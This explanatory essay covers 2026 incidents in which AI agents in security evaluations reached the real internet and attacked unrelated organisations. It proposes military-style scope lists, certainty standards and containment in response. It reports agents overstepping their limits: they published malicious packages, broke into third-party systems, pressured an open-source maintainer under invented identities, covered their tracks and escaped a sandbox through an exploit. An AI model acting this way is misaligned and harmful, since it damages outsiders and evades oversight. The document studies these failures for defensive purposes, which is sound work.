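# Requiring AI agents to identify what is in scope before they take consequential actions

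## The problem: agents that attacked real systems during tests

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or online accounts. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the reader can still decide what to do with it, but an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the records. An agent's action is consequential if it changes, exposes or damages something outside the agent's own workspace, or if it is hard to undo. Whoever sets a task usually has some limit in mind. That limit is the task's scope: the systems, accounts, people and kinds of action that someone with the authority to do so has permitted.

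During 2026, agents in several security tests went past such limits and attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. In some cases they mistook those organisations for part of the exercise. Armed forces have long dealt with a deadlier form of this error. Their written procedures for it cover how sure a soldier must be of a target, what harm to expect around it and what to try before shooting. Similar procedures could require an agent to establish that its target is in scope before taking any consequential action. A target is the system, account, data store or person the agent aims the action at.

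### How the tests work

AI developers test how well their models can attack computer networks, largely to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". The practice system is in a test environment, which engineers build for the exercise and intend to isolate from real systems.

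Designers fill test environments with realistic detail because they want to know what a model could do against a real network. A realistic company website therefore doesn't prove that an agent has reached the real internet, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers also switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in released products, because they are trying to measure the underlying model. The models in Anthropic's incidents still had their ordinary safety training but lacked these filters, which would have blocked the attacks.

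### Four incidents, seven runs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, found three incidents and published them on July 30. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, covers all four.

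A contractor, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Anthropic told the model each time that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, the model could reach the open internet because of a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. No prompt listed the systems that belonged to the exercise or limited where the model could search for the flag. Each run involved a single copy of the model and lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

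Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to hack a fictional company. About thirty actions in, it used credentials it had found inside the exercise and reached the real internet. It also found setup instructions for the company's new developers, which included installing a particular Python package from PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. That package did not exist. If the model published a package under that name with hostile code inside, the fictional company's machines would probably download and run it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, though it seems a plausible one.

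To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It spent hundreds of actions trying to get these. It looked for free phone services, tried to use credentials for online payment processors, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number before finding a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it, less than an hour after it went up. One of the fifteen, a scanner at a security company, leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

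Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated machines to check them for malware. That kept the damage small, but the model had done nothing to limit it, having put the code where anyone could install it. It was also unaware that the company whose database it entered existed. Early in the run, it noticed that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page looked like the real internet, and reasoned that publishing there would in that case be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern because it did not recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for its connections, which were genuine, and because it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof of staging. When the security scanners began to install its package, it took them for a scripted part of the exercise.

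In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended system for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company. It found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose web application it could reach over the internet. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was a real website, but attacked it anyway. It downloaded every user's email address, read user data and secrets, deleted a user account and pulled chat histories, stopping only when the application's backend no longer responded. This was the most aggressive of four runs of the same exercise, all of which attacked the same business. In July, Anthropic said this incident had the most serious impact of the three it then knew about.

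In the third incident, an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target because the environment was configured to shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine and ended up on the public internet. It used about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) to test whether this internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned the network addresses around its old target and found machines that belonged to unrelated organisations, which it mistook for other competitors' targets. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and planted a script for controlling the machine remotely.

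About two hundred actions later, this model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. In the other six runs, no model stopped because it had understood that its target was real. This stop looks like luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic replayed the transcript from the same point.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognized that it could no longer finish and issued the command to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times and kept working between attempts. It found the same route to the internet that the research model had found, and it found a third party's machine, where it read a password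 in a file and made itself administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model ran out of tokens. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, largely because the model had tried to abandon the task.

### Cases outside Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a case of its own in late July. Its set-up differed in that UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models through a security challenge 122 times in all, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took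 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code, and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm in the real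 world. The institute's security team noticed the activity only because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of noticing.

Nobody had told the agents in UK AISI's case that they had no internet access, which weakens the most obvious excuse for the four Claude incidents. Other excuses remain, and some are reasonable. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the intended limits. UK AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training would not need that instruction. Yet some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. UK AISI could not at first tell how far the agents believed that they were acting in a fiction.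 *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later simulated replications, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked even where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had no open route out of their test environment, so they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape. OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack requests for the test.

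Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and UK AISI had connected its agents deliberately. Once online, Meta's model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Martin said the common failure was that "they weren't being monitored". Better monitoring would surely have shortened most of these attacks, but it would not have been enough by itself, because an alert helps only if someone can then say what the agent may and may not do. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could go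 on.

### Anthropic's change of assessment

In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment is whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend, including respecting the limits they set. The argument was that Anthropic had told the models something false about their surroundings. A capture-the-flag task is an instruction to attack, and in their written reasoning the models kept describing the real systems they met as parts of the exercise. On that view, they did what they were instructed to do while holding a mistaken belief, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable. It made one exception, judging that the lengths Mythos 5 went to to publish its package fell short of good behaviour whatever the model believed.

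In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew most of this and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. Its researchers had by then read the models' reasoning more closely, questioned the models at intermediate points in the transcripts, rerun the transcripts with edited evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They found two faults, present to different degrees across the incidents. The first was biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to support continuing the task. For instance, when separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output from the incident in isolation, they mostly recognised that it came from a real system. The second was recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

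There is good reason to prefer the later reading, because it rests on experiments, while the earlier one relied on the models' own accounts, and because it is less flattering to Anthropic, which published it. It is still open to doubt. The evidence comes from seven runs by four models trained in different ways, Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

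Parts of the July account still hold. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and it found that the models pursued only the assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. In UK AISI's case, however, the agent covered its tracks in public.

The remedy depends on which reading is right. If the July reading had held up, careful network configuration and truthful prompts would have been enough, and agents would have needed no special procedure for identifying targets. But if biased reasoning is part of the cause, an agent may still explain away accurate evidence. A rule that merely told the agent to be sure of its target would then rely on the same faulty reasoning.

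METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the four incidents under an agreement with Anthropic. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers gained employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems in October.

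METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026, so the detailed account of what happened in the four incidents is, for now, Anthropic's own. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which concerns a different document, Anthropic's internal risk report of August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from that report, did not have the wider access, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

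### Whether a system is real and whether the agent may act on it

Public discussion of these incidents has focused on whether the agents knew they were on the real internet. An agent about to attack a system also has to determine whether someone entitled to permit the attack has done so. Whether the system is real doesn't settle this, because companies routinely hire security testers to attack their live systems, and a simulated system can still be off limits. The internal research model assumed that the machines around its old target were simulated and assigned to other competitors. Had that been true, no outside company would have been harmed, but nothing in the model's task permitted it to attack other competitors' machines. It had no grounds for treating the machines as in scope just because it believed they were part of the game.

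Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of why the two questions need separate answers. It answered the first correctly, since its reasoning described a real website with real users rather than a simulation. It attacked anyway because it had decided the business was in scope for two bad reasons. It could reach the business from the exercise network, and the business had almost the same name as the fictional company. But the business was reachable because somebody had set up the network wrongly, and the similar name was a coincidence. Neither meant that the system's owner had given permission. When Anthropic's researchers later asked the model who had authorised it to attack a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had no such authorisation, though it had almost never raised the matter during the run.

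A human tester who found that the target was a live business with hundreds of users would normally stop and call the client. Opus 4.7 treated the discovery as another detail of the exercise. Yet the model still seems to have been sensitive to permission. When the researchers edited the transcript, a realism cue (evidence that a system is real rather than simulated) did not change its behaviour, but an authorisation cue (evidence about whether the agent has permission to act on a system) sharply reduced its attacks. An agent that tends to respect permission can therefore still do great damage if nothing prompts it to check whether it has permission.

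Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that PyPI was simulated, so it had no reason to consider who had allowed it to publish there. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but assumed that the machines it encountered were part of the exercise and in scope. These two models and Opus 4.7 had different views of what was real, but all three assumed without basis that their actions were allowed.

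Permission is also easier to settle in advance than whether a system is real. An agent has to infer whether a system is real, and designers deliberately make test environments hard to tell from real ones. Permission depends on whether a person has granted it, and that person can write the answer down beforehand or give it when asked. A list of permitted systems would have ruled out the business with the matching name, whether or not the agent believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic thought its models would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompts had been clear about what was in and out of scope. Whether a system is real still matters, because a mistake about permission can do far more harm outside a simulation than in one.

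Military procedure has tools for each part of this problem. Positive identification (PID) requires soldiers to be reasonably certain that a target is legitimate before they attack it. Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is a method for predicting, before an attack, the harm to people and things that are not the target. All fifteen systems that ran Mythos 5's package were non-targets in this sense. Escalation of force (EOF) is a sequence of warnings and lesser measures that soldiers use, where time allows, before they use lethal force.

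## Writing the scope: lists of what may and may not be touched

Armed forces make most decisions about what troops may attack before an aircraft takes off, and they record them in three lists. The joint target list contains validated targets, which staff have checked against the commander's aims, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders on when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. The restricted target list contains valid targets that troops may attack only in certain ways, perhaps because a strike would destroy a useful source of intelligence. Each entry gives the restriction, the reason for it, the command or agency that asked for it and the person who can approve an attack. The no-strike list contains places and entities that troops may not attack at all, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

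### How US forces keep a no-strike list

The American rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A 2018 edition replaced it, so some details may have changed.

The rules sort protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity. Category I covers medical, educational, religious and diplomatic sites, the property of aid organisations, refugee camps, prisons, dams that could flood civilian areas and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II covers housing, markets, stadiums, banks, food stores and most public utilities. A place in either category can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes.

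Nominations can come from military units, intelligence agencies, allies and other government departments, and commands should expect tips by phone, fax, email and personal visit. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees checks for wrong coordinates, duplicate records, names that don't match their identification numbers and sites in the wrong category. The commander of US forces in the region approves the list, should appoint one coordinator to manage it, and must send updates down to every level. When any of the three lists changes, staff compare it with the others for contradictions. They must also check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

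Adding a place to the list is much easier than removing one. If a place is at risk, a command can list it before anyone has verified what it is. Normally only the regional commander or a chosen representative can remove a place, and the command must record the time and the reason. The exceptions are when troops are under fire from a protected place, and urgent cases in which intelligence confirms military use. This is sensible because many people can die if a building is wrongly removed, which is worse than the military missing an opportunity because one was wrongly listed.

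The rules only partly guard against old information. Commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old when they estimate the harm around a target. The commander of the operation can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the protected places nearby. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff added in a footnote that the limit doesn't set a schedule for refreshing intelligence databases. Staff could therefore work from recent photographs of a neighbourhood and a years-old record of what the target was.

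Computer networks can also go on the no-strike list if they support something protected, such as a hospital or a water system. Staff identify them by internet or web address and, where they can, by the physical location of the machines. In 2015 no standard procedure existed for recording these entries, so staff had to add them by hand.

### What penetration testers put in writing

The nearest civilian equivalent is the paperwork for a penetration test, in which a client hires people to attack its systems and find weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the military term "rules of engagement" for this paperwork and includes a template. The template has space for the addresses that testers may attack, an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone, the schedule, the permitted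 techniques, data handling, the people to call if something goes wrong, and signatures. Once the client has signed, the testers can do anything within those limits without asking again.

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide that working testers wrote for one another, says testers should confirm that the client owns an address before attacking it. The client can't authorize an attack on a system it doesn't control, and a mistyped address can lead testers to break into another company's systems. If the client rents its servers from a cloud provider, the testers may need the provider's permission too.

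Human testers can work from a fairly sparse scope document because they already know that breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime. Anthropic's prompts listed no permitted systems, and UK AISI's didn't forbid the agents from acting on the open internet or deceiving people.

### Three ways a list can fail

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. Officers had the agency's street address but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets. This method was far too crude for bombing, and it led them to a building about 300 metres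 from the right one. Staff then checked the location against databases of protected sites and found no conflict, because the databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it took a real business for a fictional company with almost the same name. In both cases, the target was identified too loosely, by a street address or a name. Agents will often meet this problem because companies share names and machines change addresses. A scope entry should therefore identify a system in at least two ways, such as by its exact web address and its owner. It should not consist of just a company name or an unchecked range of addresses.

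On October 3, 2015, the crew of an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list at the correct location, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, had sent US forces its coordinates again a few days earlier. In an investigation published the following April, US Central Command found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and that a communications failure kept them from receiving the list in the air. Their intended target was a building about 400 metres away that Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. When they entered its coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that matched a verbal description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their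 headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice the match.

A correct list is of little use if nobody checks it just before acting. An agent's scope may be written in a contract that the agent never sees, or in a prompt that it read thousands of actions ago. Engineers can make every outgoing connection pass through a program that blocks any address that isn't listed, whereas no equivalent device stops an aircrew from firing on the wrong target.

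The most recent case is still under investigation. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a US Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 deaths, most of them children, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. According to The New York Times (2026), military investigators preliminarily found that the strike was a targeting mistake. The school building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian base that US forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command had derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

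An analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. The targeting software also had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) released a letter asking the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

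Much of this comes from unnamed officials. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) describes an inquiry that had stalled for months because leaders had not ordered the usual intelligence review. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon meant to withhold its findings until after the midterm elections. DeCamp notes in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) that the Trump administration had still not admitted carrying out the strike by then.

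If the account is right, a warning about old data did little good because people in a hurry could dismiss it. A scope entry for an agent should stop working on its expiry date, so that someone has to renew it before the agent can continue. The military's 90 days would be far too long for many computer systems. Cloud providers reuse addresses, so one that belongs to the exercise in the morning may belong to another customer by evening. The internal research model's permission to attack its target's address should have ended when the target machine shut down.

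### Keeping exercises and real operations apart

During a NATO exercise in the Aegean in October 1992, the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga fired two live missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, which was on the opposing side, killing five of the destroyer's crew, including the captain. A US appeals court described the events in *Aktepe v. United States* (1997), a lawsuit by Turkish sailors. Officers on the Saratoga had decided to simulate a missile attack. They woke the missile crew without warning and did not tell some of them that it was a drill. An operator then gave the order to "arm and tune", which the men at the consoles took to mean they should prepare for a live launch. The supervising officers didn't realise what the phrase meant.

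Standard military practice is to open exercise messages with the word "exercise", often repeated three times, and frequently to close with it too. Separate phrases mark a real emergency during an exercise, such as "real world" in American usage and "no duff" in British and Canadian usage. These labels help, but people can miss them. In January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a drill with a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill". An employee who said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise" sent a missile warning to phones across the state.

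The agents in Anthropic's incidents mistook real systems for part of a drill, the reverse of what happened on the Saratoga, where people took a drill for the real thing. The label the agents had received made this mistake more likely. A military exercise label applies to one message at a time, but Anthropic told its models that their whole environment was simulated, so they could take anything they later came across, including PyPI, for part of the simulation.

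Test designers can also mark fake things as fake. Internet engineers have reserved certain domain endings, such as .test and .example, and certain blocks of addresses, so that they never belong to a real organisation. If the fictional company had used a reserved domain name, Opus 4.7 could not have attacked a real company with the same one. The drawback is that the model can tell from an obviously artificial name that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. Designers who want realism can at least check that nobody has registered the names they invent. Calling a task an "exercise" should never widen its scope, so an agent with permission to attack one machine should still attack only that machine.

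### Allow-lists and deny-lists

An allow-list sets out what the agent may act on and forbids everything else, while a deny-list permits anything it doesn't list. A deny-list alone isn't enough for consequential actions on the internet. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after it lost the one it was meant to attack, and nobody could have listed all of their owners in advance. Nor would anyone have thought to list the security companies whose scanners installed the Mythos 5 package.

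Soldiers need a positive reason to attack a building even if it isn't on the no-strike list. The military system is therefore closer to an allow-list with a deny-list on top than to a deny-list alone, and agents need the same combination.

The main objection to allow-lists is that they get in the way of useful work. A research agent has to open pages that nobody could have listed beforehand, and an agent running a security test may need to download tools. Listing permitted actions as well as places solves much of this problem. An agent might read public web pages freely but log in, upload, send messages or change data only where the list allows it. Some risk remains, because a request that looks like reading can still overload a fragile server or leak private data in its web address.

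A deny-list is still useful for exceptions within the permitted area. For example, a client may open a whole block of addresses to testers except for the mail server. If the lists conflict, the deny-list should take precedence. It also helps if different people write the two lists, since one may catch the other's mistake. As in the military, adding a prohibition should be easier than removing one. Anyone involved, including the agent, should be able to put a system off limits at once, but only the owner of the scope should be able to open one up.

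### Instructions and network controls

People can state a scope in the agent's instructions or enforce it with software that blocks forbidden connections. Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked its testing partners to do both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises that every prompt should set out the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. The prompt should phrase those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

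The difference in wording matters because a claim about the environment can turn out to be false. An agent that finds a working connection then has to explain it, and the models in these incidents often did so by deciding that the internet was simulated. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if somebody has left a connection open.

Some evidence suggests that clear instructions work. Anthropic tried several authorisation cues on Opus 4.7, and the most effective, a forceful note that access was prohibited, stopped the attack altogether. A reminder that only explicitly named systems were in scope usually stopped Mythos 5, but the reminder lost much of its effect within a few turns.

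In other tests, a written scope did not stop models from going outside it. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the software running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and when the models concluded that the setting was artificial, they were right. In related tests, models argued their way around explicit prohibitions, for example by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry wasn't really "attacking" the registry. A scope that forbids publishing anything leaves less room for such arguments than one that forbids only "attacks".

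These results support making containment the main safeguard. UK AISI concluded from its own incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". A firewall works the same way however persuasive the agent's reasoning is, and engineers can test it before the work begins. Anthropic now advises that cyber evaluations should by default have no internet access and connect only to the model itself, and that testers should verify this before every evaluation. It also advises testers to have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

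But containment failed or was missing in all of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Ordinary network rules are also coarse. If an agent needs Python packages, a rule that allows connections to the public registry may also let it publish malware there. A private mirror that permits only downloads would solve that problem, but engineers would need a similar arrangement for every other service the agent uses.

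The case for also requiring good conduct from the agent is stronger outside the laboratory. An agent that manages a company's email or cloud servers needs access to real systems, and nobody can isolate it from everything it might damage. Anthropic holds that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". That is the right aim, but it would be unwise to rely on it yet. In security tests, where full isolation is usually possible, testers should rely mainly on containment. In everyday use, narrow account permissions can partly replace containment. For example, an agent that only needs to read a database should have a login that can't write to it.

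Having both layers helps only if they can fail independently. If one person writes the prompt and configures the firewall from the same wrong idea of which machines belong to the client, the prompt will permit the agent to access a stranger's system and the firewall will let it through. The Belgrade planners also had a second check, but it relied on data that had the embassy in the wrong place.

### A model scope statement

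The statement below is for a small penetration test. The company and people are invented, and the addresses come from the reserved blocks.

> Priya Nair, head of security at Example Ltd, owns this scope. Only the owner can add to it, but anyone at Example Ltd can remove something from it. It is valid from 09:00 UTC on 7 December 2026 to 18:00 UTC on 11 December 2026. Outside these times, do not act on any system. You may attack the web application at portal.example.com and the server at 192.0.2.20, both of which Example Ltd owns. You may download packages from the mirror at 192.0.2.50, but do not upload anything to it. Ask the owner before you change or delete any record. Do not touch the mail server at 192.0.2.30, even if another system connects you to it. Everything else is out of scope, including systems with a similar name, a nearby address or a login that happens to work. This applies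 whether you think a system is real or simulated. Do not create accounts, publish anything or contact anyone other than the owner. If you cannot finish the task within this scope, stop and say so. We will accept that as a valid result.

Everything unlisted is already forbidden, but the line about the mail server keeps it off limits if somebody later widens the scope to the whole block of addresses and forgets what else is in it. The rule about real and simulated systems lets the agent decide whether it may attack a system without first working out which kind it is.

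Engineers can build the firewall rules from the same statement and give a copy to the agent's monitor. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to use monitors that have been given the scope, and to end any run that goes outside it. Before the test starts, someone who didn't write the statement should check who owns each listed system, then try to reach a few unlisted ones from inside the environment. The test isn't ready to start if any unlisted system responds.

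Few people will write a page like this every time they ask an agent to tidy a shared folder. For routine work, an organisation could write one standing scope for each agent, covering the accounts and folders it normally needs, and let users add to it for a single task. Each addition should expire when its task ends, because otherwise additions could pile up until the agent can touch nearly everything.

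## Deciding how certain the agent must be

A written scope specifies which systems an agent may attack, but the agent still has to decide whether a given system is one of them, and it will rarely be completely sure. Soldiers have the same difficulty with targets. For the invasion of Iraq, US commanders issued every soldier and Marine a laminated card, dated January 2003, which Human Rights Watch reproduces in *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*. Troops needed positive identification (PID) before they attacked, which the card defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". For soldiers without PID, the instruction was to "contact your next higher commander for decision".

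The card gave no numerical threshold for reasonable certainty, but it included an instruction to ask someone more senior when that certainty was lacking. An agent could follow that instruction even if nobody had told it exactly how certain it must be.

### What the law says about doubt

The card applied a basic principle of the law of armed conflict, that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets. Much of the modern wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 extends the rule to things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such a place for military action must presume that it isn't. Article 57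 requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross interpreted this to mean that a commander with even slight doubt must call for more information. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

Read literally, Articles 50 and 52 would forbid an attack while any doubt remained, but *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) points out that states have never fought that way. The diplomats who drafted the protocol argued over how much doubt should count and never settled it. Australia wanted the presumption to last until someone had established the person's status. Belgium and Britain wanted it to lapse once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.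 The conference rejected both amendments. Britain's military manual now applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. There is wide agreement that nobody may attack on speculation alone, but none on how much more than speculation an attacker needs.

The American position changed on July 31, 2023. Until then, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual held that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, according to a passage quoted by Lawfare, a website on national security law. One reason for rejecting a presumption was the fear that fighters would exploit it by staying among civilians, according to an article in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the US Army's academy. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of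 War Manual* announced that the new edition describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) describes another addition, a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets.

The revision makes protection the default presumption but does not specify how much evidence overcomes it. A lawyer who has advised on targets criticized this omission in another article in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series. The lawyer wrote that targeting almost always involves some doubt, so it would be unthinkable to invoke the presumption without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes it.

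### Whether the standard should move with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss think that looking for one fixed degree of certainty is a mistake. They dislike the word "positive" in PID because it suggests a fixed threshold, whereas the law looks to the circumstances. In their view, the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, under which an attack is lawful when

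> value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability on the left is the product of the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the strike destroys it, and how closely its destruction is tied to the effect the attacker wants. The probability on the right is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the strike does damage. Suppose an insurgent commander may be in a certain building. Live video of the commander walking in would raise the left side far more than an informant's report from several days ago would. If killing the commander would disrupt the enemy during a battle, a significant chance of error might be acceptable. The same chance of error might rule out a strike on an ordinary fighter.

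The formula is meant as a way of thinking about doubt, not as a rule to apply mechanically, because no one can put exact figures on the values it uses. Commanders still decide for themselves when they are certain enough.

Schmitt and Schauss summarise firmer standards that other scholars have proposed. Geoffrey Corn borrows from American search law, in which police need more information for a more intrusive search. Corn would let troops attack ordinary military personnel and equipment on reasonable suspicion, but would require probable cause for objects that are normally civilian. For civilians taking part in the fighting, the evidence would have to show that they are more likely than not lawful targets. Adil Haque would require at least reasonable belief for every attack and would raise the requirement steeply as the target's value falls. Haque reasons that mistakenly killing an innocent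 person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one.

One objection to a sliding standard is that the attacker makes every estimate it depends on. Someone who wants to strike can exaggerate the target's value until the doubt seems acceptable, and an outsider will struggle to prove afterwards that the judgement was unreasonable. Stating the standard in words rather than numbers makes this worse, because "likely" can mean a probability of only 55% in the vocabulary of US intelligence agencies. Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, studied mistaken attacks by American, British and German forces and found that different groups differed on how much verification the law requires.

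In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the strike team had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State attacker. The officer who approved the strike had heard that the team was more than reasonably certain. An Air Force investigation later blamed confirmation bias and other factors, and found no violation of the law. A critic could fairly say that requiring "reasonable certainty" did little to prevent the error and made it much easier to excuse afterward.

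Two arguments support the sliding standard. A fixed percentage would also require judgement, because somebody has to estimate the probability, and a patrol under fire cannot be as certain as a planner with weeks to spare. The second argument is strong in war but seldom applies to agents, because an agent in a security test can usually wait for an answer without anyone coming to harm. So although it makes sense to require more certainty from an agent when an error would do more damage, there is much less reason to let it accept more doubt because the target is valuable.

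### Deriving a threshold

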